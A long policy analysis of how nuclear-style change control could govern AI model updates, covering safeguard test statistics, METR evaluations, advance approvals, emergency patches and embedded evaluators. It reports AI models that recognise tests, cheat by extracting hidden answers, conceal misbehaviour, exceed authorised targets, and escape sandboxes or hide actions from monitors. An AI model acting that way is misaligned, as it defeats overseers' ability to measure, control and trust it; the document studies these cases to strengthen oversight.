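Under the restated criteria, whether a search tool or a larger token budget needs consent depends on how much it raises the risk. The nuclear guidelines allow up to a 10% increase in accidents or a doubling of a component's failures. Engineers can sometimes calculate both increases because pumps and valves have failed often enough to leave a record. No comparable record exists for AI models helping people to make weapons.

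### Relative increases without an accident rate

A developer can sometimes estimate a relative increase without knowing the absolute risk. Suppose the expected harm from misuse is

attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to harm × size of the harm.

An update that changes only one factor changes the expected harm in the same proportion. If a classifier used to miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests and now misses 1.1 per cent, the expected harm rises by 10 per cent, whatever its initial level. "More than minimal" can then refer to a safeguard's failure rate, which testers can measure.

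The other factors may change too. People may make more attempts once they learn that the classifier is weaker. A more capable model's help is more likely to lead to harm, and nobody can measure that likelihood directly. A small rise in a virology score could double the likelihood or leave it unchanged. For gains in ability, the developer has to rely on capability limits and expert judgement, so the calculations below apply mainly to safeguards and misbehaviour.

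### How many test runs a claim takes

Suppose a safeguard gets through n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

To show that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, a developer needs 3 ÷ 0.0002 = 15,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the developer needs about 23,700 runs in total. Even a safeguard that fails on average once in 10,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 runs without a failure.

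The same bound applies to published results of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Zero cases in 100 runs would rule out rates above 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3 per cent. Either result would be strong evidence that Astra improves on Sol, but wouldn't show that it oversteps less than once in 10,000 tasks.

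Criterion (ii) requires a comparison between two versions, which takes many more runs. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real increase of that size, at 80 per cent.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed per version |
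|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 155 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 13 million |

These tests would still miss one real increase in five. A developer that made 52 harmless updates a year would also get two or three false alarms.

The cost depends on how long each run is. Testing one version with 185,000 chat exchanges of 500 tokens each would cost about $925 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. If each run were instead an agent's task that used 10 million tokens, it would cost $18.5 million. Testing also takes people's time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day but in practice take at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and several reviewers have to check runs that may involve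 cheating.

Testers need fewer runs if they choose prompts on which the safeguard often fails. Detecting a doubling in the failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 takes only 155 runs per version, but the developer then has to argue that the failure rate in ordinary use has changed by the same proportion.

The formula also assumes that the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects an increase. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that the failure rate has not doubled. If the true rate is still 1 in 10,000 after the update, this would take about 260,000 runs per version with the same error rates.

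The NRC treats an increase that engineers can't discern as negligible, but a test can miss a real increase. Suppose an update doubles a model's failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and the developer runs each version 15,000 times. About a third of the time, the new version will show no more failures than the old one. The developer should therefore state the smallest increase that its test could reliably detect. If that is larger than the permitted increase, finding no difference is a poor reason to go ahead without consent.

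### Why real use differs from test runs

The 3/n bound assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the same mix of requests the model receives in real use. Suppose the 15,000 runs consist of 150 prompts repeated 100 times each. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the developer has only 150 independent observations, and the bound is 2 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent.

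Models do behave partly like this. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testing new prompts is therefore more informative than repeating old ones.

Attackers also look for a prompt that works and share it, rather than choosing prompts at random. A weakness that testers would meet once in 15,000 prompts may therefore account for most of the dangerous requests a week later. Even without attackers, if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one relevant exchange a week, a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 would have meant 100,000 failures a week.

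At such low rates, grading errors can outnumber real failures. If grading software wrongly flags one run in 1,000, it will report about 15 false failures in 15,000 runs, alongside one or two real ones. Similarly, METR does not report how long a task models can complete with 99 per cent reliability, because it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the answer.

Capability tests may err in the other direction and exaggerate what a model can do at work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal results improved much more slowly from June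 to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a regulator that relied on such tests would sometimes require consent for an update that had changed little in practice, though this is a less serious mistake than trusting a safety test that misses what attackers do.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

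Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use. The measured failure rate is then the real rate multiplied by the share of tests that the model doesn't recognise. In this invented example, the real failure rate doubles but the measured rate falls:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure rate | 2% | 4% |
| Tests recognised | 50% | 80% |
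| Measured failure rate | 1% | 0.8% |

Running the test more often would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. A result with no failures is also weaker evidence. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the 15,000 runs as tests, only 1,500 are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000.

A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently. Testers can't easily tell whether recognition affected behaviour, because they mostly learn of it when the model mentions it in its reasoning, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests silently. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, since he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His inference holds only if models behave better when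 they recognise a test, and the scores alone can't show whether they do.

A fall in detected misbehaviour is not enough to screen out an update as beneficial, because the newer model may have learned to avoid detection. METR raised this concern after evaluating Sol, which sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this, but could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the question, since doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

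Developers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. A replayed task should be harder for a model to tell apart from a live one than a puzzle written to tempt it. The developer can also compare the forecast with the model's behaviour after release, but this would reveal a gap only once people are using the update.

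### Twenty small updates

Suppose a developer makes twenty updates, each of which raises the frequency of some harm by 10 per cent, the most that the nuclear guidelines would usually allow. The frequency is then

1.10^20 ≈ 6.7

times what it was at the start, although no single update needed consent. The allowance of a factor of two for component failures grows much faster. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in 10,000 would miss about 82 per cent of them after thirteen permitted doublings. At a reactor, another criterion would normally stop the licensee long before that, but an AI developer could rely on it only if the regulator had written an equivalent one.

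The nuclear allowance for doses works differently, because each change may use a tenth of the margin that remains. After twenty such changes, the share of the original margin left is

0.90^20 ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent.

Suppose a classifier misses 0.2 per cent of dangerous requests and the limit is 1.2 per cent. After twenty updates it would miss about 1.08 per cent, more than five times the starting rate but still within the limit. Under this kind of allowance, the total never crosses the limit, but the updates can use up most of the safety margin the regulator saw when it approved the system.

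Small increases accumulate in this way because 10 CFR 50.59(c)(3) makes each evaluated change part of the baseline, even before the licensee publishes an updated report. Without that provision, an engineer could evaluate a new pump against a cooling system that the plant no longer has.

### Comparing with the original approval

A regulator could instead require the developer to compare each update with the originally approved version. The twenty updates would then count as one increase to 6.7 times the original risk, which is far easier to detect. Detecting a single 10 per cent rise from 1 in 10,000 takes about 13 million runs per version, but detecting the combined rise takes only about 15,000.

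This remedy burdens the developer, which must keep the original version in working order and run it on every new test. It also has a loophole. Suppose a developer has cut its classifier's failure rate to a fifth of what it was at approval. If the original were the only baseline, the developer could undo the whole improvement without seeking approval, although users and the regulator may have come to depend on it. Comparing each new version with the updated baseline as well would prevent that.

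The better rule would use both comparisons and require consent if either exceeded its limit. The limit on the total increase would need to be higher than the limit on each update, or the first 10 per cent increase would reach it. If risk could at most double in total, the developer would need consent for the eighth update that raised it by 10 per cent, since 1.10^7 is about 1.9 and 1.10^8 is about 2.1. After granting consent, the regulator could use that version as the new starting point. Australia's offshore rule on series of modifications is also based on the total increase but sets no numerical limit.

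A fixed ceiling would add some protection against errors in the comparisons. If no version may fail more than twice in 10,000 runs, the developer can test the latest version alone. The NRC's 2026 proposal would limit both the increase in risk from each change and the plant's total risk.

### When the evaluator corrects its method

All these comparisons assume that the developer measured both versions in the same way, as criterion (viii) requires. METR's best-known measure shows how hard that can be. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert would need, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR tests each model on tasks of many lengths and fits the curve

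chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in that fit. The software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to raise the estimates for strong models and lower those for weak ones, so the mistake did not cancel out in comparisons of old and new models. The correction reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

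Under the nuclear definition, a developer would probably have needed consent to adopt this correction, because it made models look further from any capability limit. Requiring consent to fix a plain mistake seems strange, but the regulator would need to know about the correction anyway, since the baseline's old figures would no longer be comparable with new ones. METR handled this well for its own purposes by recalculating the other models' horizons and listing the correction in a public log.

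METR also found that reasonable alternative methods changed the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change only improved its record, because the software fitted a steeper curve. An update that only removed careless mistakes could therefore look like a loss of ability.

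Another check left out the publicly available tasks, and the same model's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Nobody could apply a 10 per cent limit to a measure this sensitive to the choice of tasks.

In June, how METR treated cheating mattered even more. GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes exploited its test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

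| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR did not consider any of these results robust. A baseline should therefore include a rule for scoring cheating, set before testers see the results. It should also fix the wording of the instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that had counted cheating as success for the approved version but as failure for the update could have reported a large fall in ability that came entirely from the scoring.

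### Replaced and saturated tests

Evaluators have to replace their tests as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, changed some of the existing ones and moved to different testing software. The estimates changed as follows:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
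| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The two versions of GPT-4 are a useful test of a 10 per cent limit. The later version's horizon was 57 per cent longer on the old tasks but only about 3 per cent longer on the new ones, so the update would have exceeded the limit on the old tasks and stayed within it on the new ones. The confidence intervals are too wide for either result to be reliable.

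To find out what had caused the changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, then three models on the new tasks with both. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference, with o3's horizon at 116 minutes on the old software and 119 on the new. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the tasks themselves and random variation.

A developer that replaces a test should do the same by running the approved version and the update on both the old and new tests. It has to do this before it retires the approved version. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, and it tested the March version of GPT-4 on the old software shortly before that model was also withdrawn.

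In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the expanded set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost all the tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Near the top of the range, a model's horizon depends on a few very long tasks, and in January METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more.

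A test can't detect any further increase once a model has reached the maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, but neither could beat that score. An unchanged ExploitBench result would therefore not show that an update had raised risk only minimally. A developer should add a harder test once the approved version nears the maximum score, and run that version on it too.

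The harder tests may give less numerical results. Newsroom America reports that METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new evaluations for METR staff to score. The staff found none of the designs useful, but rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A regulator can recognise that as an increase, but can't say whether it is more or less than 10 per cent.

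### False precision

These results support the more basic objection that numerical limits make judgements about AI seem more precise than they are. In a note published by METR in January (METR, 2026), one of the main time-horizon researchers wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A developer could report an increase of 9 per cent, just within a 10 per cent limit, when the true change might be anything from a fall to a doubling. The number would make the decision look objective and make it harder for an outsider to challenge.

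Comparisons are sometimes more reliable than the figures that go into them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount cancels out in a comparison, but an error that grows with ability, like the one METR corrected in March, does not. ErnestScribbler could not rule out another error of this second kind, which would arise if more skilled people had done the harder tasks.

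A supporter of the offshore approach could reply that a regulator doesn't need such numbers, because an engineer can often tell whether a change is material by reading the accepted safety case. If the safety case relies on an agent having no network access, connecting the agent to the internet is a material change, whatever the sample size. This reply is strong for new tools, new uses and other changes that make a statement in the safety case false.

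It is weaker for an update whose effects only testing can reveal. If a safety case claims that a classifier misses fewer than 2 dangerous requests in 10,000, the developer of a new classifier needs 15,000 test runs without a miss to support that claim under either test. The nuclear guidelines also accept judgement where engineers can't calculate a figure.

METR had no robust time horizon for Sol, but it concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. Because METR stated its reasons, a later reviewer could see which part of the argument would fail if a new version broke from the trend.

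## Running the screening: advance approvals, urgent fixes and inspection

Testing an update can take a week or two, and a regulator's review can take much longer, but a developer may want to release updates every few days. Advance approval is the main way to reconcile these timescales. The regulator reviews a set of future changes once, along with the tests each must pass, and the developer can then make those changes without asking again.

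### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes in advance for medical devices that contain AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a change plan in its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary of the previous version, suggests this may particularly help devices designed to evolve over time.

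According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should have three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, which should be few and specific
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their impact, covering the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

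Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds lung nodules on chest scans, and plans to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. Its protocol might require each new version to find at least 92 per cent of the nodules in 2,000 scans that the engineers have never used for training, with no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release a version that met both requirements, but not one that found only 91 per cent of the nodules. A version that also looked for heart disease would have a new use, so the manufacturer would have to apply again. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

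The FDA sees the test and the pass mark before anybody knows the result, so the manufacturer can't switch to a more favourable test afterwards. The NRC's 2026 proposal to approve programmes for revising calculation methods has the same advantage. But the nodule software does one task, for which radiologists can agree on most of the right answers, whereas a general-purpose model does thousands, and its developer may not know which of them an update has affected.

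### Planned changes in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also provides for planned changes. Under *Article 43*, a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment even if it stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn after sale, paragraph 4 does not count changes as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

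In its recital on this exception, the European Commission describes continued learning as the system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. Most chatbots don't fit that description well, because their weights stay the same between releases. But a developer that fine-tunes a model every month may not need the exception, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned for in the first assessment.

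The larger difference from the FDA's system is who approves the plan. A provider that does its own assessment would in effect grant itself advance approval, while a plan sent to an independent certifier would get an outside review.

### Which model updates a plan could cover

A regulator could approve an AI update in advance if the developer can describe the change narrowly and a test agreed beforehand would reveal the likely harm. Retraining a classifier on newly reported attacks is a good candidate, because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same requests. Other good candidates are adding documents to a library that the model searches and supporting another language once the model's refusals pass the same tests in that language. A small fine-tune on checked answers is a harder case, but a plan could limit the data, the training method and the number of runs.

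Some updates are unsuitable for advance approval, and a regulator should decide on them individually. A developer that starts a large reinforcement learning run to make its agents more capable can't say beforehand what the agents will learn. A new base model makes most of the old test results irrelevant. A tool that reaches new systems may cause harms that the baseline analysis didn't cover, and publishing the weights removes the developer's ability to correct a mistake.

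A plan would exclude some bad changes to the weights but miss others, as OpenAI's recent models show. In late September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to continue a task without the user's permission. A plan that required each new version to do no worse than the last on those two measures would have excluded it automatically. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy at the time.

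If a plan's tests miss a problem, a single approval can let it through in a whole series of updates. The approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, or earlier if the developer changes the base model or somebody finds that the tests no longer work. It should also limit the total increase in risk across those updates.

### Emergency departures

Sometimes an operator can't wait even for a quick evaluation. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a reactor licensee depart from its technical specifications without prior NRC approval in an emergency, when it must act immediately to protect the public. The NRC proposed the provision in 1982 and limited it to "reasonable action". The licensee can use it only if no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed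 senior operator must approve the action first, and the licensee must tell the NRC within an hour.

When complying with a limit would be inconvenient but there is no emergency, the licensee can ask the NRC to temporarily not enforce it, but the NRC decides. For example, repairing an emergency diesel generator might take 80 hours instead of the permitted 72. Shutting the reactor down for the last eight hours might disturb the plant without making anyone safer.

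The NRC's newer reactor rules also allow departures in a national security emergency. Under the eCFR text, a law or an official order must establish the emergency, so a licensee can't declare one itself. The same restriction should apply to an AI developer that wants to loosen its safeguards because defenders urgently need access.

Copied literally, the rule for reactor emergencies would hardly ever apply to AI, because a developer can nearly always protect the public by switching the system off. That may be the right answer, but it can also do harm when people depend on the system. An AI version could let a developer patch a failing safeguard before getting consent if:

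- people are already exploiting the failure, or probably will within days
- the developer can't solve the problem quickly by restoring an approved version, and switching off the affected function would seriously harm users
- a named senior employee approves the patch before release
- the developer tells the regulator within 24 hours
- the patch expires after 14 days unless the developer has evaluated it and obtained any consent that it needs

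OpenAI's temporary edit to the system prompt, made while it was withdrawing the GPT-4o update, would probably have qualified as an urgent fix. If OpenAI could have restored the old model at once, it would not have needed an emergency power, because the old model would already have been approved under this imagined scheme.

Most urgent patches would not need the emergency power either. A developer that adds a filter and removes nothing can usually treat the change as an exempt tightening. The emergency power is for patches that replace one protection with another, or interrupt users in ways that could hurt them. The regulator should review every use, because developers might be tempted to call routine changes emergencies. A developer that used the power every month would either have inadequate safeguards or be passing off routine changes as emergencies.

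Stopping an agent should never need consent, because no regulator could usefully take part in a decision made within minutes. In September, one of OpenAI's models got onto the internet during training. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

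### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

A regulator could take part in the decision to restart. OpenAI stopped important parts of its training twice in two months, and both times it decided alone when to resume. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training efforts in August, after the Hugging Face breach, and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

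OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, when the research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

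OpenAI said that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A persistent group of agents might still find a difficult route, as the agents did in July. On 22 October, the day before the public learned of the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

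The pauses were a sacrifice that no law required, so they are decent evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but weaker evidence that it resumed at the right time. Under a restart rule like the one the NRC imposed at Millstone, the agents could not run again until the developer had shown that its description of the containment was once more accurate and an outsider had confirmed the repairs.

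US agencies have recommended part of this. On 16 October, three of them published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Under the practices, outside auditors should assess the controls, but the company's senior leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

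### Vetoes inside the company

OpenAI had proposed stronger internal checks on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

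*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese report on OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, describes how the review would work. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case.

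The dissenting report and the veto would address a weakness seen at San Onofre, where engineers had doubts but no power to stop the project. The plan for new problems resembles the Australian rule on outdated safety cases. However, the guidelines give auditors enough access to check the argument but no veto, so everyone who has a veto works for the company that wants the model.

The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so a new tool or a looser classifier on a finished model would fall outside it. OpenAI's November account of its later review stages says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations, which leaves the company free to decide which of them the group sees.

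### What embedded evaluators may see

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to host outside evaluators, and both have since started doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the main assignments.

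| Evaluator and host | Subject | A condition that matters for change control |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | METR publishes its results |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
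| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the least generous terms in detail. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one internal model and the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand and may request redactions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will send the unredacted findings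 to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

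Conversations with employees may reveal a change that nobody recorded. George Galatis's questions at Millstone were more useful than the plant's paperwork. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. A change-control law would need to protect employees who report an unrecorded change to the regulator.

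Anthropic's terms look more generous, but they raise a question about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nuclear inspectors avoid this conflict because they work for the government.

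### Dividing the work between developer, auditor and regulator

The developer has to do the initial screening, because only its engineers see every change. An auditor working inside the company is well placed to check that work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. If those claims came from an approved baseline, an evaluator would also be checking which changes had made them false.

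Suppose a developer screens out 1,000 changes in a year, 20 of them wrongly. An auditor who reads 30 records at random has about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of the mistakes, and one who reads 150 has about a 96 per cent chance. But an auditor can read a record without recognising the mistake, as the 2009 inspection at San Onofre showed. The auditor should therefore also choose some records deliberately, such as those for edits to the tone of answers and for any change that weakens an earlier safeguard. The developer should keep the log in storage that nobody can alter, as OpenAI recommends for its agents' transcripts.

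The regulator should grant the advance approvals and decide on the changes that meet a criterion. Evaluators may understand the models better than a government department, which is a good reason to give the regulator their unredacted reports. But the decision should stay with the regulator, because whoever makes it has to weigh the public's risk against the product's benefits and answer for the result. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of accountability. At present the authorities mostly act after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control".

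The companies are also developing an industry alternative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to make developers show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed capability limits. OpenAI argues that a company can lose ground to its rivals if it holds back alone. Shared tests would help a regulator write advance approvals that treat developers alike, but the proposal does not set the capability limits.

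### A worked log of eight updates

Tally is an invented AI assistant for small businesses. It answers questions about tax, reads invoices that users upload and drafts emails, which the user has to send. A regulator has approved it with the following baseline, in which all the figures are invented:

- A classifier misses 40 of 10,000 test requests for help with fraud. The model's own refusals, tested separately, fail on 120 of 10,000.
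- Users get up to 2 million tokens per task, but the testers allowed 5 million.
- The analysed harms are help with fraud, wrong tax advice and leaks of users' documents.
- One advance approval lets the developer retrain the classifier on newly reported attacks, up to six times a year, as long as it misses no more than 40 requests.
- Another lets the developer fine-tune the model on tax answers that accountants have checked, up to four times a year. Refusals must fail on no more than 140 requests, and tests of wider behaviour must show no change.

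The criteria are the restated nuclear ones.

| Update | Screening answer | Criterion met | Path | Evidence filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system prompt asks for shorter answers | Screens out | None | Record only | Old and new text; a short automated test |
| 2. The developer retrains the classifier | Full evaluation | None | Within an advance approval | 36 misses; the list of new attacks |
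| 3. The developer fine-tunes the model on 3,000 tax answers | Full evaluation | None | Within an advance approval | The accountants' checks; 118 failed refusals; tests of wider behaviour |
| 4. The token limit rises to 4 million | Screens out | None | Record only | The original tests at 5 million |
| 5. The developer swaps the classifier in an emergency | Full evaluation after release | (i), (ii) | Emergency departure; consent needed to keep it | Incident record; notice to the regulator; 95 misses |
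| 6. The system prompt asks the model to match the user's tone | Developer screens it out; auditor disagrees | (i), (ii) | Consent needed; developer withdraws the edit | Auditor's note; 290 failed refusals |
| 7. The assistant can send emails itself | Full evaluation | (iii), (v) | Consent | Analysis of the new harms; tests with malicious invoices |
| 8. A smaller distilled model replaces the original, and the developer changes the grading software | Full evaluation | (i), (ii), (viii) | Consent | Results for both models with both versions of the software |

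Even for update 1, the developer had to check that shorter answers would keep the warnings about tax penalties, because the baseline depended on those warnings.

The number of failed refusals hardly changed in update 3, but a test of this size can reliably detect only a rise from 1.2 to at least about 1.6 per cent, so it could miss a relative increase of 10 per cent. The regulator had accepted that uncertainty when it approved the plan, partly because accountants would check every answer and the classifier would stay in place. The plan settles how much uncertainty is acceptable before testing, so the developer doesn't have to decide after seeing a result it likes.

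Update 5 began on the last weekend before a tax deadline, when users shared a prompt that got past the classifier almost every time. The previous version had the same weakness, and switching Tally off would have left thousands of businesses unable to file, so the duty manager approved a classifier from another product and told the regulator the next morning. It stopped the attack, but in later tests it missed 95 ordinary fraud requests, compared with 36 for the classifier it replaced. The developer could have applied to keep it, but instead retrained the original classifier under the existing plan and switched back after nine days.

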